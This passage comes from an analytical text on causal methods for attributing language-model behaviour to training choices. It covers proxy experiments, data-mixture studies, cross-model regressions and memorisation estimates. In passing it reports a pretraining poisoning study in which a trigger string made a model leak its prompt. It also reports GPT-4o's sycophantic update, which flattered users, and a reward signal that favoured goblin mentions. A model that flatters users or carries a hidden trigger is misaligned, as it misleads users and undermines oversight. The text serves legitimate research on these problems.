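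An experiment on a proxy can be sound, with random assignment and many seeds, and still estimate the wrong quantity. In the table, ψ′, a′ and y′ stand for the proxy recipe, treatment and outcome, with examples for the sycophantic chat model.

| Proxy | Example | What has to be true | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Remove the flattering pairs from the training of a much smaller model | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′) | External |
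| Cheaper treatment | Fine-tune the finished model on frank answers instead of retraining it without the flattering ones | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ) | Construct |
| Cheaper outcome | Measure the loss on polite corrections instead of counting how often the model backs down | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ) | Construct |

Running the experiment on a smaller model answers the same causal question for a different training recipe, but replacing the treatment or outcome with one that takes less compute changes the question.

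### Choosing data with small models

Most people who use small models do not need the effect to be the same size at both scales. A developer choosing between two datasets, for example, only has to know which is better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small models identify the better dataset. The study trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 pretraining datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. In each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the better one was defined as the one whose largest models had the higher average score across ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the datasets by a single model of 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and used roughly 2 percent of the compute.

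Some of the errors occur in near ties, where even the true winner is uncertain because the largest models' scores varied between seeds by up to 2 percentage points (one standard deviation). Other errors are real reversals, in which one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. A scaling law, which fits a curve to results at several sizes and extends it to larger ones, could in principle predict these reversals. But none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried made better decisions than the simple ranking for the same amount of compute. The reliability of small models also varied a lot between tests, and no test measured a disposition like sycophancy, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about how well small models predict the effect of data on such behaviour.

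Small experiments can also mislead because they usually use the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this practice can pick the wrong dataset. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a widely used web dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original dataset gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

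Both comparisons are valid for their own learning rate. But the team training the full model will tune the learning rate to whichever dataset it receives, so the developer needs to know which dataset is better when each has its own best settings. Finding those settings for every dataset would take many runs, even with small models. Wang and colleagues propose instead training the small models with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, ten to a hundred times lower than usual.

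Their reasoning starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step reduces the loss on the test text by approximately

ηA − η²C,

where A measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text and C reflects the curvature of the loss, which makes large steps overshoot. Suppose A is 10 and C is 40 for one dataset, and A is 8 and C is 10 for another. At a learning rate of 0.01, the reductions are 0.096 and 0.079, so the first dataset wins. At 0.1 they are 0.6 and 0.7, and the second wins. A very low learning rate makes the curvature term negligible, so the ranking depends only on how well the data suit the test text.

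Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on 23 datasets, using larger models with hyperparameters tuned to each dataset as the standard. The rank correlation between small and large models, which is 1 when both put the datasets in the same order, rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92. If scores are roughly normally distributed, those correlations correspond to picking the better dataset in about 78 and 88 percent of pairs. The result that Wang and colleagues consider poor is therefore close to the 80 percent that Magnusson and colleagues call a strong baseline. The two figures measure different things, however, because Magnusson and colleagues trained their large models with the same hyperparameters for every dataset.

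The remedy has only been tested on models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on each text once. It is also better suited to ranking datasets by loss than to studying behaviour, because a model trained at a hundredth of the normal rate learns much less and may never show the behaviour.

### Behaviours that small models do not show

A behaviour that appears only above some scale cannot be studied in smaller models. If neither the treated model nor the control shows the behaviour, the difference between them is zero, even if the treatment would change a larger model. For example, a model can abandon a correct answer under pushback only if it gave one first. Testing a model too weak to answer medical questions therefore cannot show whether the preference data would make a stronger model back down.

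Results from small models alone, however many seeds are used, cannot show whether the effect will change at a larger scale. König and colleagues conclude that someone has to train larger models to check. They cite successful predictions from smaller models, including one by DeepSeek's researchers, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But they also cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the composition of the pretraining data stayed the same, which is a serious limitation when the treatment is itself a change in the data.

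Sometimes a small model seems to lack the behaviour only because the measure is too coarse. In Magnusson and colleagues' study, the small models were so weak at programming that their accuracy was useless for ranking the datasets. But the average probability they gave to the correct solution predicted which dataset would produce the more accurate large model in about 80 percent of pairs. Using this probability instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

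The probability of a correct answer can be a misleading measure because it may rise along with the probabilities of wrong answers. Training on more medical text, for example, might make every medical-sounding answer more likely. Similarly, a chat model could become better at predicting polite corrections and still be more likely to agree with the user. Comparing the probabilities of the agreeing and correcting answers would avoid this problem, but it would not measure how often the model backs down.

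### Estimating the effect of a data mixture

Small models are also useful when a treatment has too many possible values to compare in pairs. In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture of coding, instruction-following, mathematics, factual knowledge and safety data used for SFT. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model 512 times. For each run, they drew a pool of examples and recorded its average difficulty, complexity and writing quality. They then chose a mixture at random, drew 100,000 examples from the pool in those proportions, and scored the trained model on benchmarks.

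Their method assumes that the expected score for a pool with features x is approximately

g(x) + θ₁(x) log T₁ + … + θ₅(x) log T₅,

where T₁ to T₅ are the shares of the five kinds of data, g(x) is a baseline for that pool, and each θ measures the return to one kind of data. To estimate the returns, Tang and colleagues use double machine learning. One model predicts the score from the pool's features, and another predicts the logarithms of the shares. Subtracting these predictions leaves the variation in scores and mixtures that the pool does not explain, and relating one to the other gives the estimates of θ. The predictions for each run come from models fitted without it, to limit overfitting. A causal forest, which combines many decision trees, allows the returns to differ between pools.

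Tang and colleagues chose the mixtures at random, so there was no confounding for double machine learning to remove, although they present removing it as a benefit of the method. In this experiment, the method can only reduce noise and help show how the effects vary.

The other assumptions are less secure. Each score has to be what its mixture would produce under the stated procedure, the 512 mixtures have to cover the region of interest, and the effects have to change smoothly. The formula also implies that doubling a share always has the same effect, whether from 5 to 10 percent or from 20 to 40. Since the shares must add up to 100 percent, no share can change on its own. If mathematics doubles from 20 to 40 percent while coding halves from 40 to 20, the predicted change is the difference between their θ values, multiplied by log 2. Whether adding mathematics helps therefore depends on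 what it replaces, even if its θ is positive.

Tang and colleagues then used the estimates to choose a mixture of 800,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. This also assumes that mixtures keep the same ranking as models grow. On the benchmarks used to make the estimates, the mixture chosen by one version of the method averaged 62.3, compared with 60.0 for equal shares of each kind of data. On benchmarks held back from the estimation, it scored 48.0, compared with 49.6 for equal shares. Chance could explain gaps this small, and the results give little reason to think that the chosen mixture made the model better in general.

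### Fine-tuning in place of pretraining

In privacy research, substituting fine-tuning for pretraining probably exaggerates how much a model memorises. To test whether a model would memorise private documents, researchers often fine-tune an already trained model on them for several passes and check what it remembers. In pretraining, the model would typically see each document once and then train on billions of tokens of other text. Fine-tuning gives it more exposure to the documents and less opportunity to forget them. König and colleagues argue that these experiments therefore overstate the privacy risk of pretraining and could lead developers to sacrifice performance for protection they do not need.

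There is evidence both that additional passes over the training data increase leakage and that models forget what they saw early in training. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, inserted a batch of random strings while training a 110-million-parameter language model for one pass over web text. Some strings appeared once and others up to 100 times. They then tested how easily an attacker could tell the inserted strings from similar ones by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them. This became harder as training continued, however often the strings had been repeated.

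Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found a similar pattern when they added benchmark questions and their answers to the pretraining data of a model trained on 210 billion tokens. Questions that appeared four times inflated the model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times inflated it by 19.

The argument is strongest for text that appears rarely and early in pretraining. Widely copied documents are repeated many times there too, and there is little time to forget text that appears near the end. If a company plans to fine-tune a model on its customers' records, fine-tuning is the treatment of interest rather than a proxy for it.

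A model can also forget individual documents and still retain a behaviour that many of them taught. In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk added poisoning data to teach the model to reveal its prompt whenever a trigger string appeared. This data made up only about 0.1 percent of the tokens, but the finished model leaked significantly more of its prompts when the trigger was present.

### What a treatment can cause and what it did cause

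Researchers also deliberately fine-tune models to misbehave. Suppose the developer trains a copy of the chat model entirely on flattering conversations, and its rate of agreement with users' mistakes rises from 40 to 95 percent. This shows that flattering data can make the model sycophantic, but not that it did so in the deployed model. If the deployed model agrees 60 percent of the time and would have agreed 57 percent of the time without the flattering pairs in its preference data, those pairs contributed 3 points, compared with 55 points in the fine-tuned copy.

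The two effects differ partly because the deployed model received a much smaller dose, mixed with other data. Different treatments can also produce the same behaviour. Training on insecure code or on reckless medical advice can make a model misaligned, so a deployed model's misalignment is poor evidence that its training included either. Showing that a treatment caused the behaviour requires evidence that the deployed model received it and would have behaved better without it.

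The demonstration is still useful to someone investigating the deployed model. A positive result is a reason to look for flattering data in the model's training set, while a negative result would make such data a less likely explanation if larger doses have larger effects.

Researchers who build these models can also reply that they usually want to learn how a behaviour develops, or whether a method can detect or remove it, rather than to explain a deployed model. A deliberately corrupted model is useful for testing detection methods because the researcher knows the behaviour is present and can compare the model with an uncorrupted copy. If a method misses a planted behaviour, researchers have little reason to trust it on a deployed model. A successful detection is harder to interpret, because brief and concentrated fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training would. Planting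 the behaviour through a small share of the pretraining data, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, makes the test more realistic, since the behaviour then has to survive the rest of training.

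## Comparing models that have already been trained

Developers have published thousands of trained models, and comparing them costs far less than training new ones. König and colleagues call this the observational approach. The researcher treats each model as one observation, records what is known about its training recipe, and looks for differences in behaviour that correlate with differences in training. But developers chose the recipes, so confounding is a constant risk.

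### A base model against its chat version

The simplest comparison is between a chat model and the base model it was made from. The two share all their pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain why they behave differently. If the base model agrees with users' mistakes 35 percent of the time and the chat model 60 percent, whatever the developer did in between added 25 percentage points. That usually includes SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, each with its own data. Preference training could account for all of the 25 points or none. The intermediate checkpoints that Yang and colleagues used can separate the stages, but many developers release only the base and chat models.

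The prompt format often differs between the models too. A chat model is normally prompted in a conversation format, often with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), while a base model continues a text. If each model gets its usual format, the measured difference includes the effect of the format. If both get plain text, the chat model is tested under unusual conditions.

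*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 18 open models that had undergone reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics or code, with the model it started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on benchmarks from the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on the others, which suggests that the gains are narrow. However, the models' developers had used different algorithms, settings and mixtures of data, so the comparisons cannot show which of these mattered. The main search also covered only models with at least ten likes on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, which probably left out many that worked badly.

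Hu and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, training three models from the same starting model of 1.5 billion parameters. They used the same algorithm and settings for each, with 40,000 problems in mathematics for one, code for another, and knowledge-heavy subjects for the third. Training on mathematics or code helped with the other but not with subjects such as law and medicine, while training on the knowledge-heavy problems helped with both mathematics and code. The experiment separates the subject of the training data from each developer's other choices, but it has few runs, so chance differences between seeds remain a concern.

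### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Comparing successive releases has the same problem, as a well-known case of sycophancy shows. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

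OpenAI still had both sets of weights, so it could give both versions the same prompts and system prompt. A higher rate of sycophancy in the new version would be convincing evidence that the update caused it. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in that update, including new ways to use user feedback, changes related to memory, and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

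The published evidence that this signal contributed to the sycophancy is circumstantial. The signal was new in the update, and OpenAI thinks that users' preference for agreeable answers probably made the problem worse. OpenAI also believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It presented this as an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. OpenAI does not report training a version of the model without the new signal.

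OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. This doesn't show that the sycophancy came from combining them, because none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so one change could have caused the whole problem and still have looked beneficial. The A/B test, which compared the new model with the old among a small number of users, had a similar weakness. It could give a sound estimate of how much users liked the update, but its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn.

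A controlled comparison would have trained versions of the update with and without the feedback signal, and with and without the other changes. Suppose the four versions had agreed with users' mistakes at these invented rates:

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feedback signal | 40% | 42% |
| With the feedback signal | 43% | 60% |

Adding the feedback signal to the old recipe raises agreement by 3 points, while removing it from the full update lowers agreement by 18. Both are correct measures of the signal's effect, but they use different baselines. Removing the other changes from the full update lowers agreement by 17 points. The two reductions total 35 points, but the full update raised agreement by only 20, so the rise cannot meaningfully be divided into a percentage for each change.

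Testing every combination of just the three named changes would take eight versions, each with several seeds. But OpenAI would need only two of those versions, trained from the same checkpoint, to learn whether the update would still have been sycophantic without the feedback signal.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's later post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from*, has more direct evidence about a reward signal. OpenAI's models had begun mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of that difference may come from the prompt rather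 than training, because the Nerdy system prompt called for playful language.

OpenAI examined the training itself by comparing answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to otherwise similar answers that did not. OpenAI had not made this check for GPT-4o, where it only argued that a reward was likely to favour the unwanted behaviour. The check does not show how much the reward changed the model. Measuring that would again require training without the reward.

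Changes across releases are harder to interpret. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but they would have fallen even with unchanged weights, because users could no longer select the personality that produced most of them. GPT-5.5 never had the personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's SFT data, so the habit had probably spread from one model's output into another's training. OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data. If the habit disappears, comparing releases won't show which measure was responsible.

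### Matching and regression across models

With many models, a researcher can try to compare like with like. Matching pairs each treated model with an untreated one that resembles it in size, data and release date, and averages the differences within pairs. Good matches soon run out, so most studies use regression instead. A simple version is

score = a + b × treatment + c × log(compute) + d × other features + error,

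where treatment is 1 for models that received it and 0 for the rest, and compute is the amount of calculation used in training. If the formula has the right shape, b is the average difference between treated and untreated models that have the same recorded features.

The recorded features must include every confounder for b to be the effect of the treatment. In the earlier example, affirming conversations in the SFT data accounted for 12 points of the 20-point difference between chat models with and without preference training. A regression that included the share of such conversations could recover the true effect of 8 points if some models had the conversations but not the preference training. A regression that included only compute would still give roughly 20 points if compute was unrelated to whether a model had the conversations or the preference training.

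A study of sycophancy would therefore need a record of what the SFT and preference data contained, who or what wrote the answers, the training method, how long training lasted, the base model, and the release date. But it should not adjust for consequences of the treatment. If preference training makes a model less confident and therefore quicker to back down, comparing only equally confident models would hide part of the training's effect.

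Developers rarely publish such a record. König and colleagues note that developers often keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret and leave out the data mixture of open ones. Too few models are fully documented to estimate the effect of every detail, so researchers ignore most details and assume a simple formula for the effects of the rest.

### Two studies of what makes models perform well

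In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used papers and model pages to document 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded details of each model's architecture, the number of training tokens, and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing in the training data. Many developers do not disclose these shares, so they also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages without a prompt and classified the passages. Where they could check, the share of web text in a model's passages correlated at 0.92 with the share in its training data.

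They then fitted a model based on decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding the additional features to model size and token count reduced the average error by 3 to 28 percent. The largest improvement was on Lambada, a test of predicting missing words, where the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. Models with more than about 20 to 25 percent code in their training data did better at programming and worse on several language tests, and 15 to 25 percent code seemed the best compromise.

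But better predictions are not evidence of an effect. One feature the predictor used was how often the passages a model generated contained question words. These words were common in passages from the Phi and SmolLM families, whose developers used synthetic training text. The feature may improve predictions only because it identifies those families, whatever the reason they perform well. Liu and colleagues accept that causal claims need experiments, and they trained several 460-million-parameter models with different shares of code and web text. The results mostly agreed with the analysis of published models, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50 percent web text than with 30 percent. These experiments remove the confounding, but the models were small and trained only briefly, so the results may not hold at larger scales, as with any proxy.

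Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used far more models and far fewer features. Their 809 models appeared between October 2022 and March 2025, and the outcome was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression is

log-odds of score = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder,

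where the log-odds is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. There are three periods, and compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores, the developer for about 14 percent, and the period for only a few percent, while 47 percent remained unexplained. Compute mattered much more among the best models because it grew almost 5,000-fold over the sample. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the best early model's performance to compute, and 88 percent of the best late model's. They interpret the period effect as algorithmic progress that all developers shared. It raised the log-odds by 0.692 between the first and last periods, while ten times as much compute raised them by 0.789. This progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or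 about 7.5.

The sample contains less information than its size suggests, because most of it comes from a public leaderboard where 770 models derive from 211 base models. The regression gives each fine-tuned version the token count of its base, so models with the same base share a compute value even though they differ in ways that nobody recorded. These differences may account for some of the large unexplained variation. Even among models from the ten main developers, after allowing for developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The compute figures for some proprietary models are outside estimates, but excluding these models did not change the main conclusions.

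In the regression, shared progress includes everything that raised scores over time except compute and fixed characteristics of the developer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the way economists infer technological progress from the growth that other inputs do not explain. The unexplained part may include better algorithms, but it also includes any other change the data do not record.

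### Calendar time as a confounder

Newer models differ from older ones in architecture, training methods, data and much else. Developers have also made their training data more like the tests, so better performance for the same compute does not necessarily mean that they have found better ways to train. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much this affects comparisons between models. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding questions and answers in a similar format, even if the test questions themselves are not in the data.

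Some models that developers called base models were trained on instruction data during pretraining. One study compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those released before and after November 2023, by which time developers' reports had started to mention such practices. After adjusting for compute, the newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

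Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not adjust for the amount of test-like training data because most developers had not disclosed it, so they gave every model more such data. They fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, leaving a gap of 0.5 points between the two groups on each test. Neither gap was statistically significant.

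| Comparison, allowing for compute | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer against older models, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with task fine-tuning against the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

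The last two rows come from a check on the method. Fine-tuning only one set of the older models created a gap similar to the original one, and fine-tuning both sets removed it. So training on the test task can by itself produce such a gap, and the adjustment can remove a gap known to have this cause.

König and colleagues object that the adjustment changes the question. Researchers wanted to know how pretraining affects what a model can do, but after the fine-tuning they are measuring how well each model adapts to the test. Suppose that newer models score 60 and older ones 53, and that both score 65 after fine-tuning. The newer models may have scored higher at first because they had trained on test-like data, or because they had a better architecture, which helped them on an unfamiliar task but no longer mattered once every model had practised it. The scores would be the same in both cases.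 Similarly, if fine-tuning on frank answers made all chat models equally frank, it would not reveal why some had been more sycophantic before.

Another result is less open to this objection because it involves no fine-tuning. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in MMLU's format, listing the four options and asking the model to choose one, the newer models were clearly ahead. Because their advantage depended on the format, it is unlikely to come mainly from greater knowledge or from having memorised the MMLU questions. Together with the other results, this is strong evidence that much of the apparent progress on these tests came from preparation for them,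 though not that all of it did.

This also affects how to interpret the 7.5-fold figure, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem in MMLU-Pro, the test that Mertens and colleagues used. Some of the shared progress may therefore be progress in preparing models for multiple-choice tests, and some of the differences between developers may be due to how much they prepared their models this way.

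### How developers' choices select the sample

Adjusting for release date does not solve the problem, because models from the same year also differ in ways that affect how developers train them. Whitfill (2025) analyses one such difference, the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A laboratory tests its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use, so its choice depends on their quality, which outsiders cannot observe.

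In Whitfill's simplified version, which leaves model size aside, a model's loss L depends on the amount of training data D and the year Y:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε,

where B is a constant, Y₀ is the starting year, and ε is the part of the laboratory's algorithmic quality that the year does not explain. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of the algorithms to the data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. But a laboratory with better algorithms may instead decide that it needs less data to stay ahead, in which case the errors go the other way.

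Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the laboratories' algorithms vary, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that selection makes Ho and colleagues' observational study overstate algorithmic progress. The study gives a β of about 0.04, while experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. If selection explained the whole difference, the study would overstate algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models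 they studied.

Whitfill suggests running experiments or finding an instrument, meaning something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without affecting the quality of its algorithms. A sudden restriction on chip exports would probably not qualify, because laboratories that lose access to chips have a strong reason to work on more efficient algorithms.

Releasing only some models can also bias the comparison. Suppose that small models average 40 points on a test and large ones 60, with scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and that developers release only models scoring above 50. The released small models would average about 55 and the large ones about 63, so the difference would appear to be about 8 points instead of 20. The small models would also look unusually efficient, because the lower-scoring ones were not released. *Unraveling overoptimism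 and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) describes the same mechanism in published studies that use machine learning, where it can reverse the relationship that an ordinary regression finds.

Liu and colleagues checked for publication bias using a method that looks for exaggerated effects among the noisier estimates. The effects of the architectural choices they tested remained small after the correction. They acknowledge that the method cannot account for designs that nobody trained or reported. Selection could be a serious problem for studies of sycophancy. If developers decide which chat models to release partly by how much users like them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the less agreeable versions are more likely to stay unpublished.

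### Pooling different families

Researchers usually combine models from many families, meaning groups of models that share most of a training recipe, because each family is small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had only about five models per family for estimating how performance rises with compute. Pooling every model with a known compute figure provided far more data, but probably made the estimated benefit of compute too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the benefit of the algorithms to compute. The pooled estimate of algorithmic progress was 3.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 4.8), which was lower than the estimate within families. The interval reflects the larger sample but doesn't account for the bias from pooling.

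Even without that bias, a precise pooled estimate can fail to describe any particular group of models. When Mertens and colleagues divided the 122 models from major developers into two halves by compute, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the lower half and by 0.47 in the upper half. By the same calculation that gave 7.5 for the whole sample, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to about a 1.7-fold increase in compute for the lower half and a 51-fold increase for the upper half. Each half has only 61 models and the estimates are very uncertain, so the true difference may be much smaller. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites evidence that past algorithmic progress has mainly benefited large-scale training. If so, no single multiplier can describe that progress.

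Averaging is most misleading when the effects have opposite signs. Hu and colleagues compared several models, including DeepScaleR and STILL-3. The developers of both started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, and both models improved at mathematics. On other subjects, DeepScaleR improved by 1.7 points while STILL-3 got significantly worse. A pooled analysis of many such models could find an average effect close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, and a reader might conclude that training on mathematics does not affect other subjects. Estimating the effect separately for each recipe would avoid this mistake, but it requires several treated and untreated models per recipe, and few developers publish that many.

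## Comparing trained and untrained items within one training run

Published models differ in many parts of their training recipes. For some questions, researchers can avoid these differences by making the comparison within a single training run. They measure how one model handles documents it was trained on (the treated group) and similar documents it was not trained on (the untreated group). The items can also be something other than documents, as long as a run contains many of them. König and colleagues call the measurements on the untrained items "within-run control outcomes".

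For the sycophantic chat model, the items could be preference pairs, some of which the developer kept out of the training data. Comparing the two groups could show how training on a pair changes the model's behaviour on that pair, but not whether the preference data as a whole made the model agreeable, because the effects of training can spread to the held-out pairs.

### Memorisation as a causal effect

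The design suits memorisation well, because memorisation concerns individual texts. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define it as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. During pretraining, the model processes its data in batches and updates its weights once per batch. Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-probability that the checkpoint saved at step c gives to a sequence x if the run trains on x at step g. Let Y_c(x; ∞) be the log-probability it gives if the run never trains on x. The memorisation of x at checkpoint c is

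Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞).

For a sequence in the training data, anyone with the checkpoint can calculate the first term. The second is the counterfactual.

Another common definition avoids the counterfactual by counting a text as memorised if the model can continue it word for word from its opening. Lesci and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the model could not have done so without training on the text. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but a model can recite the months of the year whether or not a particular copy was in its training data, so the definition can count a text as memorised when it was merely predictable.

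Lesci and colleagues estimate an average rather than the memorisation of each sequence:

τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g],

where G(x) is the step at which the run actually trained on x. The average covers the sequences in the batch from step g. If the developer shuffled the data at random, it also estimates the effect of training at that step on other text from the same source.

### The simple difference and the difference-in-differences

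The obvious estimate of τ(g, c) is the average log-probability of the trained batch minus that of a held-out set. This difference is unbiased if all the sequences are independent draws from the same source and are assigned at random to a batch or to the held-out set. A researcher who controls the run can arrange this by choosing at random which examples to include. In someone else's finished run, the two groups may differ. For example, developers often remove repeated documents from the training data but leave them in the held-out set, and repeated text is probably easier to predict.

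Measuring both groups before and after the model trains on the batch accounts for any difference that already existed between them. The log-probabilities in this invented example are per-token averages.

| | Before training on the batch | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text | −3.10 | −2.60 | +0.50 |
| Held-out text | −3.00 | −2.80 | +0.20 |
| Trained minus held-out | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

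The simple difference of 0.20 understates what training did, because the trained text was 0.10 harder to predict to begin with. The held-out text improved by 0.20 because the model was learning from everything else in the run. If the trained text would have improved by the same amount without its own batch, it would have reached −2.90 instead of −2.60. The effect is therefore 0.30, which makes each token about 35 percent more probable. Economists call this estimate a difference-in-differences.

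The comparison rests on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the batch's average log-probability would have changed by the same amount as the held-out text's if the model had not been trained on the batch. The second, no anticipation, is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens.

The argument that these assumptions are enough takes four lines. Let b be the last checkpoint before step g. By definition, the effect is

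τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) | G(x) = g] − E[Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g].

The first term is the observed −2.60. Parallel trends makes it possible to rewrite the second as a starting level plus the change in the held-out text:

E[Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g] = E[Y_b(x; ∞) | G(x) = g] + E[Y_c(x; ∞) − Y_b(x; ∞) | G(x) = ∞].

(The published proof has a minus sign where this line has a plus, which is evidently a misprint.) The last term is the observed 0.20. The starting level is still counterfactual, since it refers to a run that never trains on the batch, but no anticipation lets the researcher replace it with the level in the actual run, which was −3.10:

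E[Y_b(x; ∞) | G(x) = g] = E[Y_b(x; g) | G(x) = g].

Substituting both results into the first line gives

τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_b(x; g) | G(x) = g] − E[Y_c(x; ∞) − Y_b(x; ∞) | G(x) = ∞].

Every term is now observable, and the estimator replaces each expectation with the average in the sample.

The no-anticipation assumption, that a treatment has no effect before it starts, can fail in studies of people, who may change their behaviour as soon as they hear about a programme. It holds within a training run because a checkpoint cannot depend on a batch that the run has not yet reached. However, the model may already have been trained on a copy of the same text, in which case the estimate measures only the effect of another exposure.

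Parallel trends is the more doubtful assumption, though it is weaker than random assignment. The groups can differ in difficulty as long as they would have improved at the same rate without the batch containing the trained text. The assumption fails if, for instance, the held-out text contains more boilerplate that the model learns quickly from other documents. In the example, if the trained text would have improved by only 0.10 without its own batch, the true effect is 0.40 and the estimate of 0.30 is too low. Checkpoints from before that batch can partly test the assumption by showing whether the two groups were improving at the same rate, but even if they were, they might not have continued to.

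Whether the assumption holds also depends on how one measures performance. Suppose both groups would have gained 0.20 in log-probability. The probability of a typical token would then have risen from 4.5 to 5.5 percent in the trained text and from 5.0 to 6.1 percent in the held-out text, so the trends are parallel in log-probability but not in probability.

Difference-in-differences is usually more precise as well. Some texts are much harder to predict than others at every checkpoint, and subtracting a text's earlier score removes most of that variation. Let σ² be the variance of the scores, n and m the numbers of trained and held-out sequences, and ρ the correlation between the scores of the same sequence at the two checkpoints. The variance of the simple difference is

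σ²(1/n + 1/m),

and that of the difference-in-differences is

2(1 − ρ)σ²(1/n + 1/m).

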